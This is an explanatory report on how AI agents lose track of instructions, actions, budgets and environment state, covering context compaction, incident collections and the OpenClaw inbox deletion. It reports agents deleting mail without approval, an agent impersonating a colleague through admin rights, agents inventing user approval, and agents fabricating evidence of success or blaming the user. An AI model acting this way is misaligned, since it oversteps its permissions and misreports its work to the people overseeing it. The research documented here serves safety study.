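# Safety incidents in AI agents caused by losing track of state

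## What an agent has to keep track of, and how it loses track

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Agents write and test code, sort mail, book appointments and administer servers, and a single task can run to hundreds of actions over several hours. Throughout the task, the agent needs a correct record of the instructions that currently apply, the actions it has already taken, the resources it has spent, and the condition of the files, accounts and services it works on. State loss is a mismatch between that record and the facts.

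An agent with a wrong record may delete data its user wanted to keep, send the same payment twice, exceed a budget, or repeat one step until somebody stops it. An agent with a good goal and sound reasoning can still make these mistakes, because the harmful step can follow sensibly from what the record contains. The agent's own account of its work will therefore often look fine.

The record is a piece of text. A language model keeps no memory of a task between calls, so it chooses each action based on the text the software supplies at that moment. Saying that an agent "takes" a folder to be empty means that something in its input implies the folder is empty, and that its next action depends on this.

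### The agent loop

The software around the model is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness builds an input out of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request.
2. The model reads the input and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
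3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the input and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.

The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) traces a small example through Codex, in which a user asks for a fix to a type error in one file. The model requests the file's contents on the first pass, sends a patch on the second, and runs the tests on the third. On each pass, its input includes everything that came before. Most popular agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, share this design.

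Codex resends the full history with every request, so the server that runs the model does not need to store it. The history therefore serves as the agent's working memory. If a fact is missing from it, that fact cannot affect the model's next choice unless the model fetches it again with a tool, while any false statement stays in the history and keeps affecting later choices. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) criticises existing harnesses for keeping the work, the state of the task and the judgement of whether the task is finished in one growing text, where a wrong self-assessment feeds into later decisions.

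### Compaction, sub-agents and checkpoints

Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time, and a long task overflows it. The usual solution is compaction, in which the harness has a model summarise the history, then replaces the history in the model's input with that summary. The full transcript often remains on disk. Tirmazi and colleagues explain why harnesses don't write a fresh summary from it each time. Using Claude Fable 5 to summarise a history of 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Each compaction therefore starts from the previous summary and can't recover what earlier summaries left out. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

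A sub-agent is a second loop that the main agent, or parent, starts for part of the job, with its own context window. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, a sub-agent does not see the parent's conversation, and only its final response returns to the parent. Information can be lost in both directions. A condition the user mentioned in conversation reaches the sub-agent only if the parent passes it on, and the parent learns that the sub-agent deleted a file only if the final response mentions it. Project-wide instruction files do load for both agents.

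Checkpoints are saved copies of the agent's or the environment's state from which work can resume. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes one at each user prompt and lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only one can create a mismatch, since a rewound conversation has no record of edits that are still on disk. The checkpoints also miss file changes made by shell commands and by most sub-agents. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data-cleaning agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Reverting the report does not undo the database update, so the two no longer match. After any restoration, the old history may also describe effects that no longer exist.

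### Where each record sits and how it goes wrong

**Instructions in force.** Most instructions arrive in the conversation, and many exist nowhere else. Side constraints, meaning standing instructions on how to work such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", are easily lost because the task makes sense without them and a summary that omits them still reads as complete. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6.2% of users' feature requirements, 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. Their explanation is that an agent can recover a half-built feature by re-reading its own files, but a prohibition is not recorded there.

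Instructions kept in a memory file can survive compaction. Claude Code, for example, inserts the contents of CLAUDE.md into every request. But a rule the user has since withdrawn stays in the file until somebody edits it. Claude Code also saves notes for itself, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these are loaded, whichever comes first.

**Actions already taken.** An agent's actions are recorded in its history as tool calls and outputs, and separately in the logs of the services that received them. Compaction handles long lists of finished work poorly. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the summary would only be used to check whether a given item was in the set. The resulting error rate was close to that of guessing. An agent working through a large batch has to do the same kind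 of check to know whether it has already handled a file.

Even with an intact history, an agent may not know whether an action took effect. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that when a tool call times out, the action may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up yet. A retry completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the others. The agent may look for the result, find nothing, and still not know which case it is in.

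**Resources spent.** The accurate count is usually kept outside the model from the start. The harness behind Claude Code adds up tokens, turns and dollars and reports them to the calling program when the loop ends. By default it sets no limit on turns or cost. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues that a model cannot reliably infer from its input how much space is left in its context window. An agent that has to estimate its spending from a partial history has much the same problem. The harness's count can also be wrong. In Anthropic's software, one of the usage figures leaves out sub-agents, and the cost fields may read zero after a crash.

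**Environment state** is the current condition of the files, databases, accounts and services the agent acts on. The context window holds only past readings of it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a reading as stale at a given step if it is still in the context but differs from what the agent would get by reading the same resource at that step. In the paper's example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowers the minimum to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify.

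Rereading the file would have fixed this, so it matters whether agents do it. Liu and colleagues built 40 question-answering tasks in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. Without extra help, the three models they tested answered 15, 20 and 24 of the 40 correctly. Claude Code now adds a note when a file the model read earlier changes on disk. This works for files because the harness can monitor them, but a remote database or a colleague's calendar is harder to monitor.

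### An example: tidying a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a shared folder of scanned papers by year, mail the invoices to the accountant and remove duplicates. The agent must not delete anything until the user has confirmed a list of files to delete, and it may spend at most $5 on a text-recognition service that charges 2 cents a page. Halfway through the job, the harness compacts the history.

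The summary describes the job as "sort scans, mail invoices, remove duplicates". It leaves out the condition about confirming, so the agent loses that instruction and deletes forty files that the user never saw on any list.

Or the summary is fine, but the mail tool times out while the agent is emailing the March invoices to the accountant. The email goes out, but the agent's history shows only an error, so the agent sends it again and the accountant books every invoice twice.

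The spending error is harder to notice. The agent has recorded reading 120 pages, for $2.40. A sub-agent read 90 more but returned the sorted file names without a page count, so the actual total is $4.20. According to its record, the agent still has $2.60 of its $5.00 budget, so it reads another 130 pages, which brings the total to $6.80.

In the last version, the agent remembers every instruction and follows it. It finds two identical copies of a lease and gets permission to delete one. Before it does, a colleague signs that copy and saves it. The agent then deletes the only signed copy, because it is relying on a comparison it made an hour earlier, when the two were still identical.

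### Telling state loss from failures that resemble it

An incident counts as state loss if it passes a two-part test:

- The agent's record differed from the facts when it took the harmful action.
- The harm would not have followed had the record been right.

All four versions of the folder story meet the conditions. The second condition is a counterfactual, so for a single incident someone has to judge from logs whether it holds. Experimenters can check it directly by correcting the record and rerunning the task.

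Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested Claude Opus 5 on a clinic-booking task in which the location of an appointment changed after the agent had seen it. The model booked correctly in 0 of 16 runs when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when the page carried a reminder to check, and in 15 of 16 when it displayed the current location. Showing the current location removed nearly all the failures, which makes this a clear case of state loss. A stale reading does not always do harm, however. On an insurance task, the same model looked up the changed policy again unprompted and got 10 out of 10.

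*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a messier result, from an experiment inspired by a reported case of an agent deleting a user's email. The agent was told to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told to. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted mail without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Restating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions only to 13. The lost text therefore explains much of the harm, but probably not all of it. It is hard to say how much, because the restated instruction appeared alongside the same faulty summary, and in the one session the paper prints, that summary had also changed the task to deleting mail.

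Disregarding an instruction is a different failure from losing track of it. If "do not delete" is still in the agent's input, correctly worded and in force, and the agent deletes anyway, its record was right and better memory would not have prevented the deletion.

Excessive permissions are easy to confuse with state loss because both appear in the same incidents. An agent that only needs to read one folder may have a password that lets it erase the whole drive. That access determines how much damage any mistake can do, whatever its cause. Narrower permissions would have limited the harm in many cases of state loss, but the agent would still have been wrong about the facts.

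Hostile input is text that somebody plants in a web page or file to steer the agent. An agent that obeys a planted command may have had every fact right and followed the wrong person. But if the text falsely reports that a backup has finished, for example, and the agent believes it, the agent's record is wrong and the incident involves state loss as well as an attack.

Real cases often combine these. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting is state loss, because the agent's record wrongly showed that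 it had asked Alex, and with a correct record it would have had no reason to wait. The renaming is a separate problem of permissions, since the task gave the agent no authority to change user accounts and it could do so only because it held administrator rights. Two of the agent's own observations showed that something had gone wrong, but it never used this evidence in its history to correct its record.

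## What collections of incidents show, and what they cannot show

Single cases like that one show how state loss happens. To find out how common it is, how much harm it does and when in a task it starts, researchers have collected failures from bug trackers, test logs, recorded work sessions and the press. These collections are strong evidence that agents often act on wrong information, but much weaker evidence of how often and why, because most include only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

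### 547 failures reported on GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and users can file public complaints, called issues, about a tool. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues from the pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, leaving 789. The first author and two annotators read those, discarded setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational consequences, and kept 547.

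On the study's five-point severity scale, 326 of the 547 cases were high or critical. The 176 high cases were severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and the 150 critical ones did immediate, irreversible harm. Users lost data in 170 cases and money in 48.

Each issue could carry several labels from a list of 33 risk types, so the counts overlap. These are the labels nearest to state loss:

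| Label | Issues | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive operations | 134 | Irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorisation |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | Losing a coherent picture of the workspace over time and overriding constraints set earlier |
| Resource exhaustion | 14 | Using up computing resources until a system crashes |
| Execution looping | 2 | An endless cycle of failed tool calls |
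| Environment hallucination | 1 | Acting on files, folders or settings that do not exist |

Contextual forgetting is the label closest to losing track of state, and it applies to 16% of the issues. In the study's example, an agent relied on an eight-day-old project file, concluded that the login system of a working website was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild what already existed. The label covers both reliance on outdated information, as in this example, and forgotten instructions, although the two need different remedies.

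Destructive operations are harder to interpret because the label records the harm but not the cause. An agent that deletes files after losing track of a condition the user set gets the same label as one that deletes them with the condition still in its input. The most frequent label, constraint and instruction violation (221 issues), has the same problem. In one of these issues, a developer told the agent "Do NOT modify any existing code", but it changed a configuration file, and the system then failed to start. The complaint does not establish whether the instruction was still in the agent's input when it changed the file.

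The small counts at the bottom of the table are probably too low. Al Hasan and Biswas merged an early label for infinite loops into resource exhaustion, so the two looping cases are not all the loops they found. Budget overruns have no label of their own, though a separate catalogue lists 63 of them.

The labelling was consistent. After training on 100 issues, the two annotators coded validation sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. But for each issue, all three read the same user's complaint, usually without the prompt or a log of the run, so they could agree on the label and still be wrong about the cause.

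That matters most for the study's list of contributing factors, where an issue could again have several:

- The commonest, with 244 issues, is a failure to give the user's constraints enough priority over the main task. The study puts this down to the model's attention mechanism, which a bug report cannot confirm. Some of these agents may simply have lost the instruction in a compaction, as happened in the sessions that Salle and colleagues examined.
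- "Agentic hallucination", a plausible but false picture of the system or the plan, contributed to 136 issues.
- "Contextual retrieval failure", in which the agent does not recover the true state of the system from a long or earlier session, contributed to 105.

The last two are the closest to state loss. Together they cover between 25% and 44% of the issues, depending on how much they overlap. Al Hasan and Biswas also tried to separate model faults from harness faults. In a sample of 15 issues, they attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, a result they call preliminary.

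Over 65% of the incidents arose while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. This doesn't show that those tasks are riskier per attempt, since nobody knows how many such tasks went well. Severity is easier to compare because it needs no count of successes. Of the failures in bug fixing and setup, which both require the agent to change things, 65.1% and 68.4% respectively were high or critical, compared with less than half of those in documentation and optimisation.

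Contextual forgetting may also be becoming less common. Its labels fell from 22 in September 2025 to 16 in October and 7 in December. Total labels rose from 99 in October to 179 in December, so its share fell from about 16% to 4% over those months. Longer context windows may be the reason, but the issues rarely include the model version, and the data end in January 2026.

### The Azure database

In one of the 547 cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up hosting on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the pricing tiers or what the developer already had running. Without warning, it created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and unnecessary duplicates of other services. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost roughly $30.

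The duplicate services on the bill fit the definition of state loss fairly well, since the agent acted without a correct picture of what already existed. The database is less clear. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute it to a lack of cost awareness, and an agent that knew the dataset was tiny might still have picked the expensive default. Rerunning the task with the dataset's size written into the request would show whether not knowing the size caused that choice.

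The agent appeared to have finished the job and nothing failed, so the problem went unnoticed until the invoice arrived. A smaller overcharge might never have been reported on GitHub.

### What logs of whole runs add

A bug report usually starts from the damage and works backwards, but researchers who have the log of a whole run can start from the first step. Several studies do this, including one of 95 failed runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. In these runs, seven models from 2025, in three harnesses, attempted 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

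Each failed run was marked at three points: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to find a code repository, move into its folder and build a website there. At step 2, the command to change folder failed without printing anything. The agent carried on as though it were inside the repository and wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. The first error message did not appear until step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder was not a repository. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

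Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error a single cause. The most common, at 30.7%, was false premises, meaning unverified assumptions about the task or the environment. Another 14.9% came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, and here too one label covers both. All the causes that involve misused information add up to 57.9%, which is a rough upper limit on the share of decisive errors due to state loss in these runs. Most of the rest came from missing knowledge or skill.

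The evidence needed to correct a mistake was often available. Error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. The agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. A second model reading the runs in progress flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point.

These figures probably miss two kinds of state loss. The study excluded runs that timed out or stopped abnormally, and an agent caught in a loop is likely to end that way. A run of 27 steps will also seldom fill a context window, so compaction had little chance to cause state loss.

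In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled failures in 1,642 logs from systems in which several agents divide the work. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the labelled failures, and loss of conversation history made up 2.8%. These are shares of failures, not of runs. A model did most of the labelling, and its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.77.

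Some step repetition is useful, so the 15.7% should not be read as state loss. For example, an agent may reread a file before changing it in case the file has changed since the last read. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful logs and 59% of failed ones.

### Unreported failures and uneventful runs

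GitHub issues and benchmark logs can't show how often incidents happen in ordinary use, because that requires a count of real sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide such a count in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 recorded coding sessions for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118 such episodes. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

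By comparison, 27% of the GitHub issues involved irreversible harm. The two scales differ, and GPT-5.4's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, but neither problem comes close to explaining a gap this large. Most of it must come from selection, because people are more likely to file a bug report when they lose three weeks of work than when they have to repeat an instruction.

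Context loss was a cause in 4.3% of the episodes, which is about 690 episodes, or one for every 30 sessions. This is the closest figure these collections have to a rate of state loss in real use. It is probably too low, because Tang and colleagues could see only the failures that developers complained about in the chat, and in 26.85% of the episodes they could not determine the cause from the log. The logs also came only from developers who chose to publish them, which leaves out private projects and most company work.

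Closed products are missing from other collections for similar reasons. Cemri, Pan and colleagues left out commercial agents such as Manus because they could not get the logs, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that companies often deal with incidents internally. If a bank's agent pays an invoice twice and the bank recovers the money, the incident will probably not appear in any public collection.

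Databases of AI incidents depend heavily on the press, although they look broader. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected 695 agent incidents from two of them, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, whose entries summarise a case and link to media reports. The OECD runs a third, the AI incidents monitor. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting, and may record related events separately. Their totals therefore depend as much on what gets reported as on how many incidents occur.

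The entries also give little information about causes. In the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI system wrote both the summary and the reasons for counting the event as an incident. According to the summary, the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Another entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, attributes the deletion to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". Neither entry describes what the agent's record contained when it acted, so a reader cannot apply the two-part test for state loss.

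Press reports can be wrong about who made the mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Incident collections are also poor at showing which safeguards work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that people seldom report a control that worked. If a spending limit stops a hundred runaway agents and fails once, the registry may well contain only the failure. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and the paper rules out using its counts to estimate how common incidents are or how effective controls are.

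### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After an accident, users often ask the agent what happened, and its reply tends to read like a confession. Al Hasan and Biswas quote several of these replies as evidence for the contributing factors they identify. In one issue, an agent broke a data-collection system, then invented a history of code changes to explain the crash. It later wrote that it had "tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it".

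The model writes such a reply from the text in its input, which now includes the user's accusation, much as an outsider would work from the log, even though the reply sounds like a first-hand account. This can hide state loss in particular. Suppose compaction removes an instruction not to delete anything, the agent deletes a folder, and the angry user pastes the instruction back into the chat. The input now contains both the prohibition and the deletion, so the obvious explanation is "I ignored your instruction". The incident is then recorded as disobedience, although the agent didn't have the instruction when it acted.

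An experiment on a different task suggests that a model's fluent self-criticism is a poor guide to the causes of its mistakes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which answer a 17-year-old had written, learned which one it was, and then explained their choice. One model was by far the most self-critical. Words related to "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages that the researchers read, they described the model's own reasoning. This model was also the most affected by the bias. The paper concludes that these explanations are better treated as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

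That was not a test of agents, but agents' reports on their own work give little reason to trust them more. One agent in the GitHub collection explained a skipped step by saying it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of their episodes. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence. This usually began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover.

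A confession can still be a useful lead, because an investigator can check any file or command it mentions against the log. Text that the model wrote before the harmful step is better evidence of the cause, since it was already in the input when the model chose that step. In another of the Terminal-Bench runs, an agent received the message "sudo: not found", which means only that a program for running commands as administrator is missing. The agent wrote that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed and then built the folder somewhere else, so the log shows the false belief before the error. Confirming that the belief caused the failure would still require a rerun with the belief corrected, and few public reports include enough detail for that.

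## Instructions lost when the history is summarised

The best-known case of an agent losing an instruction involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without asking. Yue blamed compaction, the step in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary. Outsiders can't check her explanation against a log, but researchers have since recreated the situation and measured how often summaries lose such instructions.

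### The OpenClaw inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on Yue's Mac mini and took her messages from a chat app. For weeks it had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, a small one she used for testing. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost the instruction during the compaction.

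Willison also describes a screenshot in which the agent runs commands to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a researcher who said it had deleted the entire inbox.

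If Yue is right about the cause, the agent succeeded for weeks because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her instruction stayed in the agent's input the whole time. Those weeks showed that the agent obeyed an instruction it could read, but not what it would do after its history was summarised.

Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of her messages was just that word. It is unclear whether her longer messages failed to reach the model while it was working or reached it and had no effect.

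The explanation for the deletion is Yue's own account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as such. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs, full prompt or developer's investigation are public. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, but wrote that she might have missed something. A leftover line could have encouraged the agent to delete mail once her restriction was gone, or even while it was still there. The agent later admitted violating her instructions and apologised, but this admission is weak evidence of the cause.

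### How compaction works, and why it favours the task

Compaction starts when the history reaches a trigger length, α × L, where L is the model's context limit and α is a fraction the harness's designers choose. The harness then pauses the agent and sends the history to a summariser, which is usually the same model with a different prompt. The agent resumes from the summary.

Salle and colleagues report that compaction usually starts when the context window is 90–95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes agents that compact well before the window is full, because models become less reliable as their input grows. Some harnesses summarise only the older part of the conversation. OpenClaw, for example, keeps recent messages intact, according to the *Compaction* page of its documentation. Yue gave her instruction before the agent read through the large inbox, so the instruction was probably in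 the part that OpenClaw summarised.

Prompts for summarising an agent's history usually focus on unfinished work. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for a summary that provides "continuity", including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. An instruction such as "Don't act until I tell you to" fits none of these categories, so it can be left out. As Salle and colleagues point out, an agent may be able to continue without a constraint but need it to continue correctly.

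Summaries also have little room for any one sentence from the user. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries were roughly 300 to 900 tokens long whether the history was 10,000 tokens or 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, the summary was on average 182 times shorter than the history it replaced.

A better prompt only partly solves the problem. OpenClaw's prompt already has a heading for constraints and preferences, and asks for any that the user mentioned. Wang and colleagues also added to Anthropic's prompt an explicit instruction to preserve every lasting constraint. On long chats, this raised the share of constraints that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with one summariser and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, so most were still lost.

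### Rebuilding the accident

In the inbox experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce what happened to Yue. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and had 460 emails to review, totalling about 157,000 tokens. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

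The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each of which the researchers continued five times with slightly different wording. The constraint survived in five summaries, which accounted for 25 sessions. The agent deleted mail without approval in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The difference is large, but 20 summaries is a small sample.

In 13 sessions, the agent deleted mail even though the user had restated the constraint. In some, it wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In others, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. An agent that invents its own approval has a false record of what the user said, so state loss can happen even when the original instruction is still in the agent's context.

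The experiment makes Yue's explanation believable, but it can't show that her agent failed for the same reason. The leftover "be proactive" line could also have caused the failure.

### How often a side constraint survives

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as "draft emails but let me send them" and "use metric units". They added one constraint at a time to the first user message of long histories in which an agent used tools, an agent did research, or a person chatted with a model. They then compacted each history and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still contained the constraint. A human labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts in all 50 cases.

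| Summariser | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic's | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic's | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

On average, 17% of constraints survived, but few individual results were close to that. The average includes two methods that do not use a language model to write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other removes words that a small program rates as unimportant, and both lost nearly all the constraints. The downloadable models in the table averaged about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, even though its histories were longer (220,000 tokens instead of 100,000), but the researchers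 tested it on fewer cases. None of these was a top model even when the study appeared.

Shorter histories gave much better results. The best results on tool use were around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. The position of the constraint also mattered. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of constraints in the first message survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% in the latest message. Wang and colleagues suspect that survival depends on the constraint's distance from the summarising instruction, which comes at the end. In support of this, halving the history raised survival to 59% for constraints in the first message but barely changed it for those in the latest, which was already close to the end.

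Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive through wording. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, a plainly worded constraint survived 9.1% of the time in tool-use histories. Opening it with "This is an important constraint" raised that to 22.0%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 24.1%. Repeating the constraint in several messages also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

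Whether an agent follows a constraint is a separate question from whether the summary contains it. Wang and colleagues measured behaviour mainly with multiple-choice questions. After compaction, they gave gpt-oss-120b a request and two possible responses, one of which broke the constraint. With summaries from the downloadable models, it chose correctly in only 51% to 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the constraint appeared again just before the question, it chose correctly in more than 93% of cases.

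The researchers also let the model respond freely on six of the constraints, because choosing between two written answers is very different from using tools. It complied 32% of the time after compaction and almost always when the constraint came after the summary. In one example, the user had asked the agent only to draft emails, but it called the tool to send one.

Even without compaction, gpt-oss-120b chose correctly in only 59% to 71% of cases when the constraint was near the top of a 100,000-token history. In many of the errors, the model disregarded an instruction that was still in its context. Compaction makes errors more frequent, but with this model a long history alone causes many of them.

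### Why real coding sessions look better

Salle and colleagues found a much better result in 44 real coding sessions. A model identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied, and a second pass checked each against the next summary. About 19% had been lost, or 24.5% according to a judge from another model family.

Much of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from what each study counts. More than a third of the 269 constraints were feature requirements, which summaries seldom lose. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded such requirements. The constraints in the real sessions most like the ones they tested are instructions on how to work and what to leave alone, and only about 64% of those survived.

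The judges also applied different standards. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as preserved if the summary stated or clearly implied it. Wang and colleagues counted it only if it appeared there as an instruction, and they told their judge to be strict.

That still leaves a wide gap. The artificial constraints in the controlled tests could explain part of it, but methods also lost most of the real constraints they were tested on. An order to use metric units has nothing to do with most of the history around it, while a real user's constraint usually concerns the work at hand. Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, in the histories of the coding agents that had worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6%.

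The summarising model probably matters more. The real sessions came from Claude Code, while the controlled tests relied mostly on much smaller models. Salle and colleagues gave three models the same prompt and the same kind of task, rebuilding an existing program under three rules against cheating. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The position of the instructions may also contribute, since people in real sessions give them throughout, whereas the GitHub constraints were all at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens.

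The 81% figure is also for a single summary, and long tasks are summarised many times. In the program-rebuilding runs, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average. Because each summary starts from the previous one, the average number missing rose to nearly two by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

### Whether agents then break the lost rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules after their history is compacted into a summary. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, worked through some harmless tasks, and then received a request that would break the rule. They never broke it when they could see the full history, but they broke it in 30% of the tests after compaction. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, the models broke the rule in none of the 18 whose summaries had kept it and in 40%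 of the other 63.

Chen also edited the summaries by hand and reran the tests, which can show whether a missing rule causes violations. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never did when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also committed violations in only 7% of tests when working from its own summaries, compared with 53% when working from a DeepSeek model's, so its apparent reliability came largely from writing better summaries.

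Two of Chen's other results help to show which rules are at risk:

- Compaction added 50 percentage points to violations of rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but only 6 points for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models tend to refuse the latter anyway, whether or not anyone has told them to.
- Compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness does not summarise. When the same rule came from the user in conversation, it added 50 points.

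Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in real sessions and found much less of it. Agents violated 7 of the 24 constraints that the summary had dropped and 26 of the 137 it had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a kept rule in 0.3%, which could also be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule had done so before the first compaction, so a lost instruction cannot have been the reason.

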